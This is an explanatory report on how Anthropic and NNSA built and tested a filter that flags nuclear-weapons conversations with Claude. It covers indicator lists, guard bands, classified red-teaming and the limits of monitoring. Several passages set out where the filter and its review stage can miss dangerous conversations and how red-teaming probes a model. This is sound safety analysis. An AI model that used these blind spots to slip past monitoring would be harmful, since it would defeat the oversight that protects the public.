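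A government can avoid depending on the engineer's ignorance by rounding the secret. If it always rounds down to a multiple of 200 degrees, then 730 becomes 600, and an engineer who knows the rule learns only that the secret lies between 600 and 799, which is 2.3 bits of information. Averaged over all possible secrets, the gap between the rounded number and the secret is about 100 degrees, and the filter wrongly blocks 10% of questions. Rounding to multiples of 100 would halve that average to 5% but reveal 3.3 bits. Under a rule of this kind, each further bit the government withholds doubles the average share of questions wrongly blocked.

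The number of bits does not measure danger. A rival who can test the process could find the temperature in at most ten trials by halving the range each time, or in at most nine if he knows it is "above 600". Saving one trial matters little if a trial takes an afternoon, but a good deal if it takes a year. The calculation also covers only what the list reveals, and someone who can put many questions to the finished filter may learn more.

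Real questions also cluster at certain temperatures. If hardly anyone asks about temperatures between 600 and 730, the guard band blocks few harmless questions, but if an ordinary kind of pottery is fired at 650 degrees, it blocks everyone who makes that pottery. The company can count those users, but only the government knows the secret. To set a sensible band, the company could report how many harmless questions each of several thresholds would block, and the government could pick one. The company shouldn't then bargain over the choice degree by degree, because each refusal would narrow down the secret.

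Topics can have guard bands too. Suppose that the tile machine has ten settings and that the secret is which one matters. A list that covers only that setting reveals 3.3 bits. Adding three harmless settings to the list reduces this to 1.3 bits, but the filter then also blocks detailed questions about those three. NNSA has not disclosed whether its list contains guard bands of either kind.

### Omissions and invisible errors

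Some secrets are hard to protect with a guard band because nobody outside suspects they exist. If the tile process also needed a pinch of salt, an indicator that mentioned salt would reveal the secret. An indicator about "any additive" would hide the salt among hundreds of other substances, but the filter would then block much of ordinary ceramics. The government might reasonably leave the subject off the list, but then the model could answer a question about salt and the company would have no reason to object. A shareable list may therefore be weakest on the secrets the government guards most closely. Few users would think to ask about salt, which limits the damage, but a capable model might suggest it without being asked.

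A list can also leave out a subject because its writers were thinking about a different danger. Lackner and Kara report on meetings, funded by the Frontier Model Forum, between nuclear security specialists and AI developers in July and October 2025. They think the main obstacle for a terrorist group that wants a crude bomb is getting nuclear material, so they consider protecting the places that hold it the most urgent task. The specialists worried most about a model that could gather and digest the huge number of public documents about nuclear sites. The organisers had restricted the project to theft and sabotage, so the meetings are not evidence that those dangers are greater than help with weapon design. But a dangerous conversation about these sites might contain no weapons physics.

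Anthropic describes the NNSA indicators as a way to recognise talk of weapons development. The filter is supposed to allow conversations about energy, and a conversation about the layout of a power station could look like one. It is unclear from the public description of the list whether NNSA included indicators for the security of nuclear sites or Anthropic relies on other safeguards for those sites.

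The company also cannot see mistakes in the entries it does receive. Suppose an official types "above 800" instead of "above 600" for the tile process. The filter now misses every question between 730 and 800, and its detection rate drops from 100% to 74%. If the company labels its test questions by the list, it will measure 100% detection and no false positives. It would get the same result from the correct list, although that list wrongly blocks 18% of harmless questions. The test measures how well the filter follows the list, so it cannot show whether the list is right. Only someone who knows the secret can find the typing error, which is one reason for the government to stay involved while the company builds the filter.

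### Trust in the people who choose the indicators

Oliver Stephenson, a physicist by training who has worked on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, raised a broader objection in the same WIRED article. He argued that when the criteria depend on classified knowledge, users have to place a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into the filter.

Outsiders have to trust that the people who write the list know what is dangerous, and Bethe and Kidder showed that even specialists with full access can disagree about that. Outsiders also have to trust them not to add subjects for other reasons. An agency could, for instance, find it convenient for AI models to avoid detailed questions about accidents at its own plants. There is no evidence that NNSA has done this, but outsiders who suspected it would be unable to check the list.

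Officials who write classification guides work under rules that make this sort of abuse harder. Part 1045 prohibits classification in certain cases and provides a way to challenge a decision. Anyone may write to the Office of Classification with a question about its policies, and the director must make every effort to respond within 60 days. The Department of Energy (2022) reported that it had checked every topic in its guidance on National Security Information for a documented basis under the executive order. The department was reviewing its own work, and National Security Information does not include Restricted Data, but the review at least left a public record. NNSA and Anthropic have described no comparable procedure for the indicator list. If the list is not classification guidance, the rules for challenging a classification probably don't apply to it.

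The best reply to Stephenson is that somebody has to choose the indicators, and anyone other than NNSA would know less. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes Wendin Smith, an associate administrator at NNSA, as calling the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for evaluating nuclear risks from AI. She was speaking for her own agency, but the claim is hard to dispute because the law has concentrated the relevant knowledge there. If Anthropic had written the indicators alone, users would have had to trust the company's guesses, which it might not have published either.

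Users do not have to take the indicators entirely on trust. If one is too broad and the filter blocks answers, a historian or a reactor engineer will notice the refusals and can complain. Complaints are a weaker check when the filter only flags conversations for review, because the user may never find out. In August 2025, Anthropic described its filter as monitoring a percentage of Claude's traffic, so user complaints may not reveal much about it.

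Users would not notice if an indicator were missing from the list. The government could ask a second group with clearances, from outside the office that wrote the list, to compare the list with the classification guides and the red-teaming results. That group could publish that it had made the comparison without describing what it found. Users would still depend on people they cannot question, but two groups of specialists, instead of one, would have to miss an omission for it to go unnoticed.

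## Building the filter without sharing the secrets

Anthropic's engineers had to turn the indicator list into a program that scores conversations, and they needed someone to tell them when the scores were wrong. The government holds the secret criteria. The company holds the users' conversations and has promised to keep them private. A filter has to apply the criteria to the conversations, and the two sides could arrange this in at least four ways:

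| Arrangement | Who sees the secret criteria | Who sees users' conversations | Who can repair errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government writes a shareable list and the company builds the filter | The government | The company | The company, if the filter misapplies the list; the government, if the list is wrong |
| Cleared company staff build the filter in a secure facility | The government and a few employees | The company | The cleared employees |
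| The government trains a filter on secret material and hands it over | The government, and perhaps anyone who can take the filter apart | The company | The government; the company can only move the threshold |
| The company sends conversations to a filter that the government runs | The government | The company and the government | The government |

To be sure that a filter handled a hard conversation correctly, someone has to both know the secret criteria and read the conversation. Nobody can do both with a shared list or a filter that the government hands over. Cleared employees could, but the company would then have to let in secret information. Officials could too if they ran the filter themselves, but the company would then have to give them access to conversations.

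### Cleared staff in a secure facility

A company could obtain clearances for a few engineers, who would read the classification guide in a government building and label training examples against it. Their labels would be much better than guesses, but the finished filter would have to leave the building to run on the company's ordinary servers. If the engineers had trained it on Restricted Data, a government reviewer would first have to decide whether it could leave. If they had brought out only unclassified training examples, the reviewer would have to check those, and the company would have something close to an indicator list written by its own employees.

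Fixing the filter would also be awkward. An engineer without a clearance who noticed a strange pattern in the flags would have to describe it to a cleared colleague. The colleague would take the description into the facility and return with a correction he would not be allowed to explain.

No AI company appears to have described building a content filter this way, although companies and governments have started to bring commercial models into secret facilities. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that OpenAI models run on a classified network at Los Alamos, on a machine that NNSA researchers use to study how plutonium ages. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing training a copy of a company's model on secret material in an accredited data centre, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.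 The government would keep ownership of the data, and the company's employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials wanted to test this first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

These models are for the government's own use, so they can stay inside classified systems. A filter for public conversations can stay there only if the conversations are sent in for checking.

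### A filter trained on the secrets

If the government trained the filter and gave it to the company, the company could run it without needing to see the guide. The company's legal right to hold the filter would depend on whether the filter is itself classified.

In the tile factory, the secret temperature was 730 degrees. Suppose officials label questions exactly according to the secret and train the simplest possible filter on them. Training finds the cut-off that best separates the two groups, and the resulting file contains one number, 730, so anyone who receives the filter has the secret. A filter built on a language model contains millions or billions of numbers, and none of them needs to be 730. But if it reproduces the officials' labels perfectly, it treats questions about 729 and 731 degrees differently, so the file still contains the secret in a form that is harder to read.

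Officials could instead label the examples with the guard band, so that everything above 600 counts as concerning. The filter would then learn 600 and reveal no more than a list with the entry "above 600". However, the filter would be much harder to check, because a reviewer can compare a list with the classification guide line by line but can't do the same with a file of a billion numbers. A model trained on secret documents may also have memorised passages from them. Kegelmeyer (2019), in slides on machine learning security at Sandia, lists both a model's parameters and its labels among the ways training data can leak.

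The law does not settle whether a file trained on Restricted Data is itself classified. The file is probably "matter that potentially contains" such data under Part 1045 in the eCFR, so a cautious official would treat it as secret until the Office of Classification had ruled. A blog at Canisius University argues similarly that if an AI model on a Secret military network gave an answer containing Top Secret information, the model itself would be Top Secret, and its operators would have to take it offline and begin cleaning the machine.

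### The Energy Department's own software

The Department of Energy has used software to look for its secrets for about 25 years. Checking documents by hand is slow. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) found that about 200 people had the authority to declassify documents. They read each document line by line, and a second person usually verified each decision to release.

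Developers at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, wrote a program called Ferret to help with this kind of review. Mason, in *Ferrets and Topic Maps*, explains how it works with an imaginary guide to car engines, taken from the department's training material for reviewers. In that guide, the bare fact that electronic fuel injection exists is unclassified. How it works is Confidential, and the fact that a particular model of car uses it is Secret. Mason then takes a sentence in which a driver says he got more horsepower from his Audi A4 by reprogramming the turbo boost and injector timing. The sentence does not mention electronic fuel injection, but Ferret finds it in four steps:

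1. The word "injector" implies fuel injection.
2. "Reprogramming" implies a computer that controls the engine.
3. Fuel injection and such a computer together imply electronic fuel injection, so the sentence is at least Confidential.
4. "Audi A4" is on a list of specific vehicles, and a specific vehicle combined with electronic fuel injection makes the sentence Secret.

The real version recognised about 1,600 concepts under about 5,400 terms, and connected them to 800 classification rules through about 2,100 implications of this kind. It processed more than 2,000 words a second on an ordinary computer. It coloured suspect passages blue for Confidential and red for Secret and showed the reviewer the rule behind each one, but the reviewer made the decision.

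Ferret needed much information that was not in any guide. For example, a document that names a product and a building may reveal what the product contains, if people know that the building handles only certain materials. The developers had to collect such connections one by one, and an outsider who obtained the collection could learn more from it than from the guide.

But Ferret keeps all of this in a knowledge base separate from the engine that searches the text. Its operators can replace the secret knowledge base with another, so the engine can leave the plant. By 2005 the department was commercialising it as "Q", according to Route Fifty's *Weapons agency finds answers with topic maps* (2005). The department could presumably give the same engine to an AI company without any risk, but that would help little, because the company would still lack the rules and can already write better software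 for reading conversations.

A neural network lacks this clean division because training mixes what it learns from secret documents with everything else. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a 2025 report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton avoided this problem by training models to predict the original markings of documents the government had already declassified. Their best approach found just over 70% of the Top Secret documents, and they warned that the training set was small and the human markings were uncertain. A filter trained on such documents would also learn an outdated boundary between classified and unclassified information, because the government no longer needs to protect what it has released. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest that future models should incorporate the official guidelines, possibly by looking them up as they work. That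 would restore something like Ferret's separation, but the filter would again be useful only where the guidelines were available.

### A filter run by the government

An agency could keep its filter in a secure facility and let a company send conversations to it. The filter would return only whether it had flagged each conversation, and the criteria would stay in the facility. Officials who found a mistake could review the actual conversation and correct the mistake the same day.

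The obvious objection is that a government agency would receive the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. No AI company is known to have such an arrangement for nuclear questions. The nearest familiar precedent is airline passenger screening. US airlines once checked passengers' names against watch lists that the government gave them. The Transportation Security Administration took over the checks in 2009 and 2010, so airlines now send it passengers' details and it tells them whether to issue a boarding pass. But a name and date of birth reveal much less than a long conversation with an AI model.

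A company could reduce the intrusion by sending the agency only the conversations its own filter had already flagged. However, the company would have built that filter without the secret criteria, and the agency would never see the conversations the filter missed.

The weapons laboratories are also careful about their own employees' conversations with chatbots. *SandiaAI chat*, from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how the lab set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own cloud account so that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives employees' questions.

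### One round of the Anthropic–NNSA work

Anthropic and NNSA chose the shareable list, which required neither clearances for the engineers nor government access to Claude's users. Anthropic describes the development as a cycle:

1. NNSA gave Anthropic the indicator list.
2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a filter.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and used them to generate hundreds of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign.
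4. It ran these through the filter and sent the results to NNSA.
5. NNSA checked whether the scores agreed with the labels that the prompts were supposed to have.
6. Anthropic adjusted its approach in response to NNSA's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle to improve precision.

FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 synthetic prompts. Neither side has disclosed how many rounds there were, how often NNSA disagreed, or whether it explained its disagreements.

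A round for the blue glaze might look like this, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Synthetic prompt | Company's label | Filter's score | Official's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for kiln settings for a cobalt glaze and how to make new jars look old | Concerning | 0.91 | Correct |
| Asks for kiln settings for a cobalt glaze, for an evening class | Benign | 0.62 | The filter should not flag this |
| Asks how museums estimate the age of a jar | Benign | 0.12 | Correct |
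| Asks which flaws in a cobalt glaze would make a dealer suspicious | Benign | 0.20 | The label is wrong; this is concerning |

The company could have found the mistake about the evening class by itself, because the filter disagreed with the company's own label. It can correct this mistake by giving the filter more examples of harmless questions from potters. The filter and the label agreed about the dealer, so only somebody who knows how forgers work would notice that mistake. One such objection may be more useful than a hundred confirmations. The company also learns from it that the rule behind the label needs rewriting and that other prompts may have the same fault.

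The no-comment policy would have stopped the physicist from correcting the engineer's spreadsheet, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has explained how they reconciled NNSA's replies with it. NNSA was probably judging whether a prompt fell under a list it had already released to Anthropic. An official can say that a filter should flag a question about dealers without saying whether any fact about glazes is secret or true. He would have to be more careful with a correction that went beyond the list, because the company would learn something new about the criteria.

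### Why synthetic prompts suited both sides

The best test of the filter would have been to show NNSA's specialists a large sample of real conversations and ask which ones worried them, but Anthropic could not do this without handing over its users' data. NNSA could have used classified knowledge to write the hardest test questions, but could not have given them to Anthropic. Anthropic considered these limits on sharing information between a security agency and a private company more difficult than the technical work.

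Synthetic prompts don't come from users, so Anthropic could send them to NNSA. Prompts that Anthropic generated from examples NNSA had cleared for release also should not contain secrets. Both sides could therefore look at the same questions and discuss the same scores. They could not do this with real conversations or classified test questions.

The second assurance is slightly weaker than the first. On the "born secret" reading, a model that generates hundreds of variations on a weapons question might produce Restricted Data by combining public facts. An engineer without a clearance would not notice. General prompts and NNSA review reduce this risk, but they also keep the test away from the fine technical details where the filter most needs testing.

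Generated prompts also tend to resemble the examples they came from. If an agency supplied 30 examples and the company made ten variations of each, the test set would contain 300 prompts but perhaps only 30 ideas. The 300 prompts would probably not include any way of asking that was missing from the original 30.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic had already published a method for turning written rules into a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) begins with a "constitution", a document in ordinary language that describes what the model may and may not help with. A constitution for the glaze might forbid help with passing off new jars as old, and permit explanations of how kilns work. A language model then writes many example conversations under each rule, along with versions in other wordings and languages. Each conversation is written to illustrate a particular rule,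 so its label is already known. The engineers train the filter on these labelled examples. If a rule turns out to be too broad, they rewrite it, generate new examples and train again.

An indicator list could easily replace the constitution in this method, and nobody would have to collect real conversations about weapons. Permitted examples matter as much as forbidden ones, because a filter trained only on forbidden examples could learn to treat every mention of a kiln as suspicious. It needs many harmless conversations about kilns to learn the difference.

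Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One of their filters checks the user's question and the model's answer together, as an "exchange", because either can look harmless alone. In their two-stage system, a filter that needs little computation checks all the traffic and sends anything suspicious to one that needs more. They also trained probes, which are small filters that check the model's internal activity while it writes, not just the finished text.

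Anthropic has not confirmed that it used either version for the nuclear filter. It has said only that its teams turned the list into a filter. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the filter as well as to test it, which would fit the constitutional method but doesn't prove that Anthropic used it. Anthropic could also have given the list to an existing language model as instructions for scoring each conversation, without any special training. Someone could change that kind of filter just by editing the list, but changing a trained filter would require new examples and more training. If Anthropic used the same or similar prompts for training and testing, the filter would do better in the test than with unfamiliar questions.

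The grading step of the published method would not transfer to nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a language model to judge whether answers had leaked information on a blocked subject. The model compared each answer with a rubric of the main topics a full answer should contain, and checked whether it covered enough of them with sufficient technical depth and practical steps. A good rubric for a question about weapon design would outline the correct answer, and much of it would be Restricted Data. An AI company without access to that data can write the rules and generate the examples, but it needs someone with a clearance to judge whether an answer would really have helped.

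### The filter in use

When Anthropic announced the filter, it was already running on a share of Claude's traffic. Anthropic did not specify the share, but Axios called it limited. Anthropic described the filter as an experimental addition for monitoring and said it could identify concerning questions in real time, but did not say that it stopped Claude from answering them. Other Anthropic filters do block answers. Anthropic's summary of its AI Safety Level 3 measures, which are stricter protections for its more capable models, describes real-time filters trained to block dangerous uses and more powerful filters that search the traffic afterwards for attempts to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic exempts some users from the blocking.

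Monitoring is a sensible way to start when Anthropic cannot fully check the filter's criteria. If a filter mistakenly flags a student's harmless question, blocking denies the student an answer. Monitoring lets the student keep working, although someone at the company may read the conversation, which intrudes on the student's privacy. But monitoring may catch a real attempt to get weapons information only after the user has received it.

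In the mistakes Anthropic reported, the filter flagged some conversations in which users were only discussing current affairs, after events in the Middle East led many people to talk about nuclear weapons. Suppose that a filter normally flags 20 conversations a week, of which five are really concerning. If a war adds 180 harmless conversations to the flags, precision falls from 25% to 2.5%, even though the filter is unchanged and still catches the same five. Engineers cannot easily prepare for this with synthetic prompts, because they would have to guess future news.

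Anthropic corrected the errors with a second system, hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together and describes what they have in common. A sudden question about how close a country is to a bomb may look suspicious on its own, but if fifty users ask it in the week of an air strike and mention the same headlines, they are probably reading the news. With this context from the summaries, Anthropic concluded that the conversations were harmless.

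The second system can remove false flags but cannot find conversations that the filter missed, because it reads only what the filter has flagged. It might also dismiss one dangerous conversation along with forty-nine ordinary ones, particularly if the user had included a technical question in a discussion of current events. Anthropic has not said how often, if ever, this happened.

Anthropic also had to decide by itself which flagged conversations were benign, since NNSA does not see them. That was easy for discussions of the news. For a conversation about an unfamiliar point of metallurgy, Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. They could write a synthetic prompt that raised the same technical question without the user's words or circumstances, and send that to NNSA. This would extend the development cycle to problems found in real use, but Anthropic has not said whether it does this.

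The best evidence that the filter worked outside the test set came from Anthropic's own red-teamers. The filter flagged deliberately concerning prompts that they wrote during routine testing of Claude. They did not know it was running, so they could not have adapted their prompts to it, which makes this a fairer trial than a planned demonstration. But Anthropic did not report how many prompts they used or whether the filter missed any. Red-teamers may also write more openly alarming prompts than someone trying to avoid attention.

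### Sharing with other companies

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped that any AI developer could use the work as a blueprint for similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA". This wording suggests that another company would make its own agreement with the agency rather than take over Anthropic's filter. The general method, a cycle of synthetic prompts and corrections, is now public. The list and NNSA's time are harder to obtain, and a company that copied the method without them would still be working from guesses.

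No other company appears to have announced adopting the approach. The Frontier Model Forum's page on its nuclear work links to the Axios article about the filter but doesn't mention any member using it. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which summarises its 2025 meetings with specialists, mentions keyword filters only as one possible safeguard. The organisers had limited those meetings to theft and sabotage partly to avoid needing weapons secrets, so the Forum was not trying to repeat what NNSA and Anthropic had done.

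A company may have adopted the method without saying so, because the list is not public and a company gains little safety from advertising its filters. The Forum could publish how many of its members have received the NNSA list and how many use it, without revealing any criteria.

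## Red-teaming AI models in classified settings

A company with NNSA's indicator list would know which conversations to watch for, but not how much its model could help the user. To find out, someone has to red-team the model (deliberately try to make it produce harmful output) and then judge whether its answers are correct. The people best able to judge answers about nuclear weapons have security clearances and cannot explain their judgments to people without them. NNSA and Anthropic therefore took the model to these experts.

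### How a classified test works

The company first places a copy of its model in a cloud approved by the government for Top Secret material. Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to Axios. A Top Secret cloud is cut off from the public internet, so cleared staff can type secrets into the model without the company or anyone else receiving them.

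From this point, the company's engineers can no longer observe the model, so they may never know if a bad setup makes its answers worse. The model may also seem less helpful to the experts testing it than the version the public uses, because a copy in a sealed cloud presumably cannot search the live web. When outside specialists tested a recent Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for help with chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic generally gave them web search and research tools, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

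Cleared experts then question the model. Unlike outside testers, they can paste in part of a secret document and ask the model to correct it, and they can recognize a right answer among plausible wrong ones. But the company doesn't see their questions, so it can't tell how hard they tried.

Knowing about weapons is also different from knowing how to get the best out of an AI model. In one of its biology exercises for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five PhD biologists with language-model specialists. A classified version would need language-model specialists with security clearances, and there can't be many of them.

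Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal can hide what information a model could provide. Anthropic therefore used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, without the usual safeguards, for much of its chemical and biological testing. It has not disclosed whether NNSA received such a version of Claude. If the testers had only the ordinary model and got no useful information from it, Claude may have lacked that information or refused to give it.

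The records of the test stay in the secure environment. A transcript in which the model correctly states classified information is itself classified, and an expert's note on what the model got wrong often is too. In ordinary red-teaming, engineers train the model or its filters on the most alarming transcripts, but they cannot have those transcripts from a classified test.

Finally, the testers write something for the company, and a trained reviewer checks it against the classification guides before it leaves. It could take several forms:

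| Feedback | What the company can do with it | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict: the model does or does not give worrying help | Decide whether to release the model or add safeguards | How serious the help is, and on which subjects |
| A severity rating, for example from 0 to 4 | Compare models, and protect the more dangerous ones better | Which answers earned the rating |
| An indicator list | Build a filter | How well the model did in the test |

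Anthropic has received at least the last of these. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, it also wrote that NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance, in order to protect sensitive nuclear information. (A system card is the report on testing and safeguards that a company publishes with a new model.)

In Anthropic's own testing, three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. The average would be 2, which none of them chose. Because Anthropic published the disagreement, readers can see that the result depends heavily on who did the testing. If NNSA's experts disagreed as much, which would not be surprising given that Bethe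 and Kidder disagreed, a single severity rating would not show it.

### Why a bad result is harder to report

The government cannot send the company a grade for each question, because the company has the same model on its own servers. The company can ask its copy the same question, read the answer, and treat the grade as an official comment on whether that answer is true.

In the tile machine example, the secret is which of the ten settings matters. Suppose the company's copy of the model always picks setting 7. If the government reports that this answer was harmless because it was wrong, the company can rule out setting 7, which leaves nine possibilities and gives it about 0.15 bits (log₂ 10/9). If the government reports that the answer was dangerous because it was right, the company learns the whole secret, which is 3.3 bits.

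Telling the company that an answer was dangerous therefore reveals much more than telling it that an answer was safe, although the company most needs to hear about the dangerous answers. The government can reveal less by pooling its results. If it asks 200 questions about different secrets and reports only that some of the answers were dangerous, the company cannot tell which ones, but it also doesn't know what to fix. An indicator list is a reasonable compromise because it can direct the company towards a subject without grading any particular answer, and a guard band can hide exactly where the problem was.

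### The record for Claude

Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it had had a formal partnership with NNSA since February 2024, but in its announcement of the filter it said the partnership began in April 2024. Axios reported that the testing also began that April. The most likely explanation is that the two sides made an agreement in February and the experts started work in April.

NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. Anthropic made the project public that November. It told Axios that a pilot programme would continue until February 2025 and would let NNSA test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had been used in a Top Secret environment.

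Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The findings it could share would presumably be about how to organise such a test, because the important answers would have to stay in the secure cloud.

When the filter came out in August 2025, Axios described the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in Top Secret environments. This purpose differs from testing whether a member of the public could misuse Claude. A government physicist who uses Claude for classified work needs it to be reliable and to protect classified information, and may want detailed help that NNSA would not want a stranger to get. Red-teaming and classified work both need a model in a secure cloud, so Claude's presence in one is not evidence that anybody is red-teaming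 it there.

In August 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working with NNSA to evaluate its models. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that President Trump had directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said whether the testing continues.

### Nuclear testing in Anthropic's system cards

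Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it did not run its own nuclear or radiological evaluations and did not publish the results of NNSA's. The company therefore relied entirely on the government to assess this danger, and readers of the card learned only that an assessment existed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, still had a section on radiological and nuclear risks. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 had a heading for "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks. By May, radiological and nuclear risks were no longer in the summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 summarises its tests for catastrophic risks under chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

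The September 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general release, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. Its table of contents has no nuclear section. In the card, Anthropic sets out two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and all the weapons-related tests it describes concern those two types.

There are several possible reasons for the change. Anthropic may have decided that nuclear weapons are less urgent, because anyone who wants one still has to obtain fissile material. NNSA may have stopped testing after the president's order. Or the testing may be continuing as before, and Anthropic may no longer see any point in giving a section to results it cannot publish. A company could say which of these reasons applied without revealing a secret.

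Secrecy keeps much of the detail of nuclear red-teaming out of the public record, whereas comparable detail has been published for biology. For its biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published the scoring scales, the experts' ratings and the kinds of mistakes they found, including figures wrong by a factor of ten or more and doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that testers who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward.

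That finding also matters for testing AI models for nuclear weapons information. A tester without access to the classified facts might conclude that a model is dangerous because it gave a confident, fluent but wrong answer about weapons, or might dismiss a correct answer because it contradicted a mistake in the public literature.

### Tests that use no secrets

A company can still test a model without a government's help by writing questions from textbooks and declassified documents and counting the correct answers. OpenAI tested its o1 model for nuclear risks without classified information, and acknowledged in the model's December 2024 system card that this limited what it could conclude about some steps in developing a weapon.

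A public test of nuclear knowledge is much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer undergraduate questions about reactor physics is unlikely to help anyone design a weapon, and testers can establish this without a clearance. A model that answers them all correctly might be dangerous or might just be a good tutor. In 2024 a company could hope that its model would fail, but models have improved so much since then that such a test can probably no longer offer that reassurance. The company cannot grade the questions that would distinguish a dangerous model from a good tutor.

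In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its published safety rules. It moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tracks for each model to a list of subjects for further research, but kept tracking biological and chemical risks. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, OpenAI treated the "thinking" version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

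A company could take the same precaution with nuclear weapons by assuming that its model is dangerous and protecting it accordingly. It would not need a classified test to justify the protection, but it would still have to decide which answers to withhold. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its own answer instead of just accepting or refusing a request, so it can discuss a sensitive subject in general terms and leave out harmful details. Training a model to do this for nuclear weapons would require somebody to specify which details are harmful.

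Amazon used an outside contractor, Nemesys Insights, for red-teaming. A contractor can bring in subject specialists and give the company an independent opinion, which is better than having engineers evaluate their own work. But hiring one doesn't avoid the secrecy problem. Specialists who have had access to Restricted Data can put no more in their report than a government expert could. Any others have to guess at the classified criteria, although their guesses are better informed than the engineers' would be.

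### How test notes could become Restricted Data

A company that seriously tests its own model also takes a legal risk. Suppose an engineer without a clearance asks a model for the secret kiln temperature for the blue glaze and gets twenty different answers. A file of these guesses would be of little use to a forger. But she then checks them against published facts about kilns and cobalt, eliminates nineteen, and marks the remaining one as correct. The file now contains the secret, even though neither she nor the model ever saw a government document.

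A red-teamer's note about a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data from the moment she writes it, under the "born secret" reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Even if she marks nothing, the compilation rule might apply, because a set of transcripts that covers each part of a problem in order, with the wrong answers removed, could reveal more than any single transcript.

Red-teaming becomes riskier for the company as the model's answers become more useful. Notes on useless answers are harmless and the company can store them anywhere, but if the model gives real help, the company may have secret material on ordinary servers, held by people without clearances and perhaps already copied into the training data for a filter. A cautious lawyer might tell the engineers to stop as soon as the answers start to look good, even though that is when the test becomes informative.

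The law gives the company some protection, since only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can rule that private work of this kind is Restricted Data. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that an engineer meant harm by a safety test. But the presumption of secrecy would probably apply to the notes until there was a ruling, and a company that asked for one would have to hand them over.

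In a Top Secret cloud, testers can follow up on a worrying answer as far as it leads, because the system is already secure enough to hold whatever they find. This is a good reason for classified testing even if NNSA's experts turn out to be no better at questioning a model than Anthropic's.

### Khlaaf's objection to the probing

Heidy Khlaaf, whose view that the filter may be moot came up earlier, made a more specific criticism in the WIRED article of October 2025. It is directed at the link between the red-teaming and the filter, and runs roughly as follows:

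1. Claude was probably not trained on sensitive nuclear material.
2. A model without that training will do badly when experts probe it for nuclear help, whatever they ask.
3. So if Claude did badly, that doesn't show that NNSA's probes were thorough.
4. A filter based on this inconclusive result, together with common nuclear knowledge, will be weak.

The first premise is plausible. Anthropic describes the training data for its recent models as public information from the internet, other public and private datasets, and material written by AI models, and nothing suggests that it includes secret files. But some nuclear secrets are public, like those in the H-bomb letter in the *Madison Press Connection*, so training data drawn from a large part of the internet probably includes some sensitive material, mixed with many errors.

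Khlaaf's second premise is too strong, because a model can also help by combining public facts. The chemical testing of Mythos 5.1 offers some evidence of this, since two of the three chemists compared its help to a knowledgeable expert's. That evidence is limited, because the third rated it 0 and the public literature on chemistry is much fuller than the literature on nuclear weapons. Khlaaf was also writing about the models of 2024 and 2025, which fit her premise better than current ones do.

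Anthropic has never disclosed what NNSA found, so the public also doesn't know whether Claude did badly. The testers may have obtained some answers that worried them. If so, the argument fails at this step, because they would have had specific results to work from.

The third step is correct. Finding nothing never makes it more likely that the testers' probes were thorough. Suppose that thorough probes would get dangerous help from nine out of ten models able to give it, and shallow probes from only three out of ten. If the model has no such help to give, both sets of probes find nothing, so the result doesn't show which set the testers used. If there is an even chance that the model could help, thorough probes find nothing 55% of the time and shallow ones 85% of the time. Someone who initially thought thorough and shallow probes equally likely should then put the chance that the probes were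 thorough at only 39% after the testers find nothing.

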